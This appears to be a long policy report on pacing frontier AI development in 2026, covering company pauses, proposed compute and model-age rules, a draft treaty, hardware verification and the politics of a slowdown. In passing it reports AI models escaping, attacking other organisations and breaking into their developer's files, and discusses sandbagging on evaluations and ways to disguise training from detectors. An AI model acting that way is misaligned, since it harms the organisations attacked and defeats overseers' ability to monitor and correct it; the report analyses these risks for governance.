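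The exact ratio may be unreliable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it cuts text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The newer method probably uses longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so an uncorrected curve would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration.

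However, Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied.

Even if the factor of seven is right, it does not show that the pauses failed. The August pause stopped reinforcement learning, and this measure covers only pretraining, so the pause could not have changed it directly. OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI doing the research. The pauses were also short, lasting two weeks and 11 days, or 25 of the roughly 325 days in the year up to the publication. If the company had stopped all work on those days, it would have lost about 8 percent of its time, which is small compared with a sevenfold acceleration.

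When research moves faster, each day of a pause also delays more progress. At seven times the old speed, a 25-day pause in pretraining would delay as much progress as a pause of about six months would have before 2026, the length the 2023 open letter asked for. But it would give safety researchers only 25 extra days.

### Workable, or short and self-defined

Supporters of narrow pauses can find much evidence in these events. OpenAI stopped specific kinds of work within days of a trigger, let safety work restart first and resumed under stricter rules than before. The September pause had a condition that engineers could test, and while testing it they found flaws that could have led to another escape. In Gan's model, a pause helps mainly if people learn from it, and here they clearly did. None of the halts became an indefinite ban, unlike some of the biological ones.

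Sceptics can point to the same record, in which OpenAI chose the triggers, decided which models counted as its most capable and judged for itself when the conditions were met. It launched GPT-6 Astra about a month after announcing that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the Astra line. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* warned in August that the slowdown might not last under commercial pressure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing and holding back models as ways to pace development, so the company sees these halts as part of continuing development.

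The first reading fits security failures well. OpenAI could identify what had gone wrong, repair it and test the repair. It also had good reason to, since it risked lawsuits and losing customers if its agents kept attacking other organisations. The record is much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a danger it cannot repair in a few weeks, such as a model whose goals nobody can check. The largest reinforcement learning run came closest to that case, and the condition set for it was the vaguest.

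Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a way to make such conditions firmer. Developers would agree on a limit, measured partly by pretraining loss, and would not go past it until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expects surprising new abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, not far below the 0.76 of the model that began solving open problems.

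Pachocki acknowledges that the measure ignores gains from post-training and that companies use different test data. Microsoft overcame the second problem by running its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies already split text into tokens in the same way, and comparing them with developers that use other methods would require a different unit.

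## Rules for a pause and ways to check them

Pachocki's proposal would limit how strong a model may become, while most other rules proposed in 2026 would limit how companies use AI to build the next model. Four of these come from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group wrote it in about a week, after AI company employees asked the US government in July for help with a slowdown. It calls its proposals tentative and assumes that the US government enforces them, with auditors working inside the companies. Other rules come from a think tank, some advocates of a narrow pause and the head of Anthropic.

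| Rule | What it forbids | What an inspector has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| All compute goes to customers | Training, experiments and all internal use of models | Whether every job serves an outside customer |
| At least 70 percent goes to customers and 25 percent to published safety research | Spending more than 5 percent of compute on capability research | How the company divides its compute, and whether it publishes the safety work |
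| Only models at least nine months old may do AI research | AI research with newer models | What the newer models are doing |
| Risk of catastrophe stays below 1 percent a month | Any work that takes the company over the ceiling | Everything that affects the risk, from training to security |
| Past a danger threshold, resources move elsewhere | Automated research beyond a threshold nobody has set yet | Whatever the threshold measures, such as the speed of progress |
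| No work on self-improvement | Training models to do AI research, and using them for it | The data and reinforcement learning tasks in every large training run |
| New models wait 60 to 90 days | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones during the wait | When training ended, and what the model has done since |

### Limits on compute

The bluntest rule lets a company use its compute only to serve outside customers and makes it leave the rest idle. The company can't train models, test ideas or run copies of a model as researchers, so progress continues only where people can make it without chips. Checking is fairly easy because any job the company runs for itself breaks the rule.

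The weak point is who counts as a customer. A company could pay an outside firm to produce training data with its model and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on anything left over from serving customers. Companies could still stockpile data before the rule began, and their engineers could keep making inference cheaper. Customers could also use the models for their own AI research. The group sees the rule as a stopgap. As it stands, the rule would also leave safety researchers without compute.

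Minimum shares of compute would let some research continue. A company would give at least 70 percent of its compute to customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The group assumes the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability research. In Gan's scenario, where half the compute normally goes to capability research, the shares would cut the speed of that research by a little more than half. But if compute kept doubling every six months, the company would have as much for capability research after 14 months as it had before the rule. The group acknowledges that fixed shares gain most of their extra time early on, when models are weaker and the time is worth less.

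Officials can't reliably tell safety research from capability research, so the group would have companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share. A company that used the share for capability research would pay for all of it and give the benefit to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them, which would make that work less relevant to frontier models. Auditors with access to the unedited records would decide which details a company may withhold. The group would start the share at about 5 percent, small enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability research, and raise it once the arrangement worked.

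The government would also test models to measure how quickly they improve, and adjust the shares. A company might then train its models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could usually catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out a hidden ability.

### Limits on which models do the research

The nine-month rule restricts the AI researchers, not compute. It delays the point at which a model is strong enough to sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor. The public would also probably get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would shrink the gap between internal and public models that worries the Institute for Progress.

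How much the rule slows research depends on how fast models are improving. The institute reported that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about 41 percent as long as the newest model can. If AI research became so fast that the length doubled every two months, the figure would be 4 percent.

| Age of the model | Task length compared with the newest model, doubling every 7 months | The same, doubling every 2 months |
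|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 96 percent | 85 percent |
| 60 days | 82 percent | 50 percent |
| 90 days | 75 percent | 36 percent |
| 9 months | 41 percent | 4 percent |

The rule is therefore a small burden if self-improvement turns out to be slow and a large one if it is fast. The AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid.

An auditor has to decide whether a piece of work is AI research, which is difficult when the same model repairs both a billing system and a training program. The group would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them. Companies could also get more out of an old model by giving it better tools, which the rule does not restrict.

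In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a shorter wait as one part of a five-part law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls it a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. The only exemptions would be narrow, for safety and alignment testing, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a Turkish news report.

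The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day version, which it may lengthen. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. NTV reported that Anthropic would wait longer if it had not reached its goals by then.

On the seven-month trend, a 14-day wait is hardly a limit, since the older model can manage tasks 96 percent as long as the newer one can. Even a 90-day wait shortens those tasks by only a quarter. The wait also needs a clear starting point, and post-training doesn't have a clear end. A company could declare a model finished, start the wait and do the last rounds of post-training during it.

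*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that safety experts thought Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI that people cannot control, and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. The main advantage of his rule is that it is simple enough to begin soon, and a legislature could lengthen the wait later.

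### Limits that depend on risk or purpose

Compute shares and model ages are only indirect measures of danger. Under the risk ceiling, several outside bodies with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

A ceiling gives companies a reason to take precautions that don't count under the other rules. A company could stay under the ceiling by withdrawing a misbehaving model or by choosing a safer design that needs ten times the compute. It could also go faster when it had good evidence of safety. The AI Futures Project considers this the best regime if officials can run it well.

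The 1 percent figure comes from the group's forecast that strict assessment would bring the total risk down to about 40 percent. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would have a combined risk of 42 percent after 18 months and 60 percent after 30, so a monthly ceiling with no end date does not limit the total. The group points out that American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash.

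Nobody can check an estimate like this against experience, because the event it describes must never happen. The closest existing model is METR's reviews of Anthropic, which describe the risk as low but give no number. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Breaking a compute rule is easier to prove. The group also worries that a monthly ceiling would give companies little reason to invest in long-term alignment research.

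The Institute for Progress wants thresholds for automated research but has not said where they should be. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, to draw them up with companies and outside evaluators. It thinks AI research is not yet automated enough to justify applying them. If AI research crossed a threshold, officials would consider moving compute and staff to other work, though progress could still be much faster than it is today. This plan leaves the hardest decision for later, perhaps when capabilities are rising quickly. But people who disagree about the future might still agree on a threshold, because sceptics expect that nobody will ever reach it.

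Some advocates of a narrow pause would ban only work that leads towards self-improvement. Companies could not train models to do AI research, work on the remaining obstacles to general AI, or set models long tasks that teach them general strategic skills. They could still sell everything else, so they would have less reason to cheat than under a ban that ended their business. But inspectors would need to know what data and tasks go into every large training run. They would also have to settle many disputes about what the ban covers, since a company could argue that practice in AI research makes its model better at biology. Even an honest company might fail to keep a model from learning a banned skill, as Moonshot found when Kimi K3.1 Pro learned to hack from training that included little security material.

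### A draft treaty that bans research

These rules restrict companies and their machines, but people could still invent better methods. In November 2025, staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, drafted a treaty that would restrict that research too. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a halt that could last for decades.

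The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, about four times the limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

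The research ban would cover better methods for training general AI, ways of training it on scattered computers that inspectors can't find, and better AI chips or ways of making them. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would still be allowed. An international body would sort the restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prevent. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

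Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but give three reasons why limits on compute would fail without them. First, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three every year. After four years, 16 chips could do what about 1,300 do now, and eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers. Second, progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress, and another jump like that could undo the treaty with little warning. Third, someone might develop a different kind of AI that needs far less compute.

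The treaty would restrict research by monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. In a similar effort after the Cold War, an international centre founded in 1994 paid Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find than a large project.

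The inspection rules have another weakness. If someone credibly reports secret AI work, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's executive council agrees by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

The draft also predates today's most important models. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much towards superintelligence just by running, so the treaty could focus on training. They warned that once models can automate much of AI development, governments will also have to control inference, which will require more invasive inspections. If METR is right that Anthropic's July models may have crossed the company's warning threshold for automated research, models may already have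 reached that point.

### How much compute new ideas need

Whether a research ban is necessary depends partly on how far researchers can get without many chips. Barnett (2025) tried to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. He estimated from the original papers how many operations the researchers had used in their experiments and how powerful their hardware was.

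Some of the most important ideas needed very little computing power. The researchers who invented the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 operations, 250 times less than the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. Together, their eight chips had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. If a government had limited every research group to eight H100s, or to the number of operations used to train GPT-2 in 2019, about half of the 36 advances would still have been possible. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

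His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and closed companies' unpublished work, so the researchers probably used more compute than he counted. But people who are short of compute learn to use it more efficiently, and some would have reached the same result with less. The study covers only pretraining, while much recent progress has come from post-training.

The trend is more encouraging for people who want to limit compute. Among advances that needed significant computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the power of the hardware about doubled each year. If that continued to 2028, a typical advance would need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, which is also the draft treaty's threshold for banning a training run. Ideas that need little computation may be running out. However, a quarter of the advances on Barnett's list needed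 almost none because they only rearranged a calculation to run faster, though testing them still took many chips.

Automated research is easier to observe than human research in one respect, because an AI system needs chips even to think about a new method. A company that runs thousands of these systems uses a lot of compute even if their ideas need few experiments. An inspector can see that compute but can't easily tell what research it is being used for.

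### Telling training from inference

Researchers have begun with the simpler problem of detecting whether a chip is training a model or running one. Running a model passes data forward through the network. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. This extra work uses more energy and produces a repeating pattern in the chip's power draw.

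Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a program to recognise AI training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. These readings do not reveal the model or the data. The 1,404 recorded runs, on nine kinds of chip, included AI training, AI inference and other work such as scientific simulation and video processing. The program was right 98.2 percent of the time.

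The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the detector. On kinds of disguise it had not seen, the detector was right about 95 percent of the time on average, but only 43 to 87 percent of the time on the hardest ones. It also mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. In a data centre with 100,000 chips serving customers, that would mean around 3,000 false alarms at any moment, so an inspector would have to look for chips that trigger repeated alarms. The largest machines in the trial had eight chips, while frontier training uses tens of thousands.

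The method assumes that nobody tampers with the readings, and software alone can't guarantee this on machines that the suspect owns. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current with a probe outside the chip instead of using the chip's own readings. He took 930 five-second recordings from a single H200 chip running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. His program told training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The step in which training updates the weights was especially easy to recognise.

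Measuring a whole building's power use would be less intrusive than fitting probes to every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulates a data centre in which one large job, either training or inference, runs alongside many small ones, and tests whether a meter outside the chips can detect the training. It also estimates what hiding the training would cost the operator. The power use is modelled, so the results need a trial in a real data centre.

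Another approach is to check the work that an operator declares. An inspector reads the code while a chip does approved work, records the chip's power draw and later checks only that the power draw still matches. The survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this method, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current that a chip draws to check declared work. According to the survey, external sensors are among the best options if governments need to verify an agreement soon. It also warns that operators can easily fake many simpler signals, for example by training 20 percent more slowly so that the training looks like inference.

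Governments could also make training physically difficult. Training needs far faster connections between chips than inference does, so the draft treaty suggests limiting the connections in some data centres. A company could then use those data centres to serve its customers but not to train a large model.

None of these methods can detect most automated AI research. An AI agent designing an experiment runs inference, as does one answering a customer's tax question, and power draw doesn't reveal the subject of the work. Inspectors could catch the large training run at the end, but not the months of work before it. To check a rule about which models do research, or for what purpose, someone has to see the content of the work.

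Some techniques might let inspectors check compliance without exposing a company's secrets. Inspectors could re-run a small random sample of a data centre's jobs to check whether they match what the company declared. Or a trusted AI system could read the sensitive records, report only whether the company had broken the rule, and then erase its memory. According to the Institute for Progress, neither technique is ready, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification.

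The institute proposes a contest to speed up this work. Teams would get small data centres, make mock agreements with one another and win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or proving that another team had broken one. This would be a much harder test than the trials so far, in which the same researchers mostly played both sides. The institute thinks a government could enforce a rule at home without waiting for the results, because the threat of legal action may be enough there.

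### Evaluators, published research and whistleblowers

Until the technology is ready, people have to do most of the checking. An embedded evaluator can ask what a job is for, read the researchers' messages and see which model is working on what. According to Punto Informatico's Italian news report *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since mid-October. Amodei wants the law to require such access and, according to NTV, suggests bank supervision as a model. An older precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

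Six people can't follow everything in a company that had to search 481 million transcripts for a few serious incidents. They will depend on AI tools, perhaps the company's own, to choose what they read. thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee can see, because they have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. Anthropic also offered the access voluntarily, so evaluators have little leverage if the company decides to narrow it.

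Requiring companies to publish their research lets far more people check it. Outside scientists can notice that a supposed safety project is really a faster way to train models. Publication also reduces the temptation to cheat, since competitors get the results. But readers can't see what a company leaves out, so someone inside still has to compare the publications with the computing records. Publishing also spreads dangerous methods, so the AI Futures Project would require it only for safety research while the United States is slowing down alone, and for all AI research under an international agreement.

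Whistleblowers are the cheapest check and the only one that works where nobody has thought to look. The group thinks that interviewing employees and protecting those who speak up might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the penalties are harsh. American law is still patchy. California protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's work creates a catastrophic danger, but the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, was still a proposal when the Institute for Progress wrote its recommendations in August 2026. The draft treaty would cancel any secrecy agreement that prevented whistleblowing and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

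Secret projects leak because they need many people, and automated research needs fewer. If a handful of managers can direct thousands of AI agents, very few employees will know what the agents are working on, and the agents are unlikely to report violations to a regulator. Evaluators with access to the computing systems can look at the agents' records directly, so they don't have to rely on such reports. These evaluators matter most for a rule on automated research, and whistleblowers are a useful check on whether the evaluators see everything.

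### Breakout time

Inspections don't catch every breach immediately, so a safe rule has to allow for the delay. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did this by capping the country's stock of enriched uranium and its number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. If Iran broke the agreement, it would need at least a year to make enough material for one weapon, compared with two or three months before the deal. Arms controllers call this the breakout time. It has to be longer than the time inspectors need to notice a breach plus the time governments need to respond.

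A pause on AI could work the same way. Governments would estimate how long a determined violator would need to get from the permitted level of AI to a dangerous one, and set the limit low enough to leave a safe margin of time. The margin depends on both the strongest permitted model and the number of chips a violator could gather, so a stricter limit on one allows a looser limit on the other.

In Gan's scenario, a laboratory working at full speed would need 18 months to reach the top of the climb from a limit set at the bottom, but only three months from a limit set halfway up. A hidden project with a sixteenth of the laboratory's compute would take four times as long, or six years from the bottom and one year from halfway. A limit set halfway up might therefore be safe against a small secret project, but not against a large company that openly breaks the rule with all its chips.

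Progress in AI speeds itself up because a better model helps to build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone to enrich the rest. This makes the breakout time hard to estimate, so some supporters of the design want to aim for two or three years to be fairly sure of at least one. They think full self-improvement could be only a year or two away, so the limit would have to be below the best existing models, and companies would have to delete some of their weights. That would help less than it seems to, because a violator could start from the best open model, which is only a few months behind the closed ones.

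If someone published a method that halved the compute needed for training, governments would also have to lower the limit or the number of chips to keep the same margin. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which might raise the breakout time to a decade or more. They preferred to keep the chips under inspection so that people could go on using existing AI.

The time to detect a breach may be the weakest part of the calculation. Anthropic took seven months to find a break-in by its own model in its own files, although it was not looking for one. If inspectors took as long to find forbidden research, a three-month margin would run out before they found it. Embedded evaluators and automatic alarms could cut the delay to days, which would allow a higher limit at the same level of safety. A margin also lasts only as long as the agreement does. The United States left the Iran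 deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

### What a rule has to contain

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) divides a pause into writing the rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. Each part fails without the others, because inspectors can't report a breach of a vague rule and nobody can punish a breach that inspectors don't find. To cover all three parts, a pause on automated AI research must meet six requirements.

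- The definition has to let an auditor classify a single job. "AI research" alone is too broad. A workable version might cover AI agents that design, run or judge experiments on training models above a stated size.
- The trigger should be something that a company can't easily manipulate. The AI Futures Project would start in earnest at about the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, but only the companies would know when that was. An outside test combined with a limit on compute is harder to dodge. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower a compute limit whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed.
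- The exemptions should depend on the size of the models and the amount of compute, and not on whether a company calls its work safety research. Any larger exemption should oblige the company to publish what it does.
- The inspection needs evaluators with a legal right of access, because a company can withdraw an invitation. Readings from chips and power lines can then look for training that the company has not declared, and protected whistleblowers can report work that the evaluators never see.
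- The penalty has to cost more than the lead that a company could gain by cheating. Part of it can be automatic. Under the draft treaty, operators must switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, so a company gains nothing by being obscure. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this kind of enforcement to payroll tax, which the government collects before the employee can spend the money.
- The end condition should name the evidence that would allow the work to resume and an outside body to judge it, with a fixed date for a review. It should also limit how much compute a company can move into automated research on the first day, or the pause may end in the jump that it was meant to prevent.

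## Who would have to agree, and whether they would comply

A rule could meet all six requirements and still fail because nobody agreed to it. A pause on automated AI research would need the consent of a handful of companies and the US and Chinese governments. In 2026 most of them took a public position on slowing down. Public positions are easy to take, so it helps to work out first what a developer would gain by breaking an agreement.

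### Why each developer would rather continue

Suppose only two developers, A and B, can automate AI research, and each must decide whether to stop. Each scores the possible outcomes by adding up everything it cares about, including profit, market position and the chance of a catastrophe. The scores below are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
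| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B both prefer a joint stop, worth 3 to each, to a race, worth 1 to each. But if B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by stopping. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so they end up racing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July.

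The table assumes that both developers think a race is dangerous. A developer that thought the danger was small might prefer racing to a joint stop. It would then not want an agreement even if it were sure everyone would comply, although a government could still impose one.

### Inspection, penalties and a safe lead

Inspection can make an agreement hold if each developer stops only for as long as the other does. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a breach early, and the other developer then immediately resumes work. A developer that cheats gets a payoff of 4 if nobody notices and 1 if somebody does, for an average of 4 − 3q. Complying gives it 3, so cheating is worse whenever q is above one third. Inspectors could therefore miss almost two thirds of breaches, but they would have to catch the others before the cheat had gained much. Each developer would also have to trust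 the other to stop, because a developer that expects the other to continue will continue too.

Penalties can make developers stop even if they don't trust each other. Suppose a developer that cheats keeps its gains but pays a fine if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability q. If q times the fine is more than 1, stopping is the better choice whatever the other developer does. If inspectors catch a quarter of breaches, the fine has to be more than 4, which is the most a cheat could win. A government can fine a company that much, but nobody can impose such a fine on the United States or China.

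If A has a one-year lead and stops for three months, B cannot overtake it in that time, so stopping alone might be worth 2 to A instead of 0. A then no longer has to continue just because B does. Amodei wants American companies to use their lead over China this way, and he accepts that the lead limits how long they can slow down. At the end of September President Trump put the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models, the best of which are Chinese, trail closed ones by four to seven months, which suggests a shorter lead. But the leading American companies have no such lead over one another, so they would have to coordinate first.

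A narrow pause may also be easier to accept, because companies that paused only automated research would keep their customers and existing products. Suppose a general pause lost each developer so much business that its score for a joint stop fell to 0.5. Neither would sign, because each scores 1 in the race. If a government forced them to stop anyway, each would gain 3.5 by cheating instead of 1, so the penalties would have to be three and a half times as large.

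That advantage could disappear if automated research is very powerful. If being the only developer to continue were worth 10, inspectors would have to catch more than 78 percent of breaches instead of a third. People who expect automated research to speed up AI enormously have the strongest reason to want a pause, but they should also expect the most cheating.

### What the employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and that nobody has the means to slow everyone at once, which is close to the reasoning in the table.

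The statement had 1,171 signatories in an early version and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and several of Anthropic's founders. In *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries. Of those, 47 percent worked at Anthropic, 29 percent at OpenAI, 17 percent at Google and 5 percent at Meta. Almost a quarter of the entries were anonymous.

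The signatories chose themselves, so their number doesn't measure staff opinion the way a survey would. They included recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers, and the 191 from Google and 62 from Meta are a tiny fraction of those companies' workforces. Still, many of the people who would have to carry out a pause at Anthropic and OpenAI signed in support of the idea, which was not true of the 2023 letter.

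The 70 comments that akrolsmir copied show that the signatories agreed on little else. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's course "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google expected that any attempt at pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but he signed because he preferred a careful plan to one improvised in a crisis.

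They also disagreed about what to pace and about China. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was not sure that automated research was the right target. His colleague Brandon Houghton warned that rules for public models alone would push the strongest capabilities into private systems that outsiders can't examine. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, opposed slowing down while competitors continued. Michael Thiessen of Google thought China had shown it wanted to cooperate.

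John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, thought the statement was valuable because it made the possible need for coordination common knowledge. In terms of the table, each developer has to expect the others to stop, and a public list of people who want the option makes that expectation a little easier to hold. But the signatories asked only for tools, and any of them could still oppose every proposal to use those tools.

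Researchers have disagreed about limits much milder than a pause. In 2020 *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers in face recognition, computer vision and AI. About two-thirds thought that studies predicting traits such as ethnicity or sexual identity from a face should go ahead only with consent or after discussion with the groups affected. More than half saw no need to ask people before adding their photos to a face recognition dataset. The questions were about ethics, so the answers only indirectly indicate how these researchers would have responded to a halt.

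### The chief executives

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' statement, Business Standard reported. Amodei went further in his 12 September essay on pacing, proposing embedded evaluators in every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an agreement with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 open letter, all backed him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

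Amodei, Hassabis and Altman supported measures short of a pause. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training", and Hassabis added that the details still had to be worked out. Altman called embedded evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Both did to some extent. OpenAI paused in September after an incident, and Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run. These cases suggest that companies will voluntarily accept delays of weeks, but nobody has tested whether they would accept longer ones.

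### The American government

Trump rejected the idea at once. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. He called the companies' warnings "a hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also thinks the risks are overblown. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported both remarks. In the table's terms, Trump rates winning alone far above a joint stop and does not think the race is very dangerous, so better inspection alone would not persuade him.

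On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls on their most capable models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

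AI Central's newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines or penalties. Without penalties, the accord does not change the choice in the table. An outside auditor could still make breaches of other promises easier to see, if the companies choose auditors who are willing to report them.

Trump's position softened a little in November. After meeting Xi Jinping, he said he could accept "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Axios estimated that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A general pause would be very hard to reconcile with his condition. A limit on automated research might be easier, as long as investors were not already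 counting on gains from automated research.

### China and the autumn talks

The Chinese government objected to Amodei's essay for a different reason. He had proposed slowing down together, but he had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. Global Times, a state newspaper, accused Amodei of wanting to contain China, according to *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (The Korea Times, 2026).

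The complaint is partly justified. A pause that both sides entered at their present strength would preserve the American lead, so it would be worth less to China than to the United States. Tighter chip controls during the pause would further reduce its value to China. A developer that is behind will accept staying behind only if it believes the race is dangerous for everyone, and Chinese officials had also been warning about the risks of AI.

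Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting limits. At a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. At the end of the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

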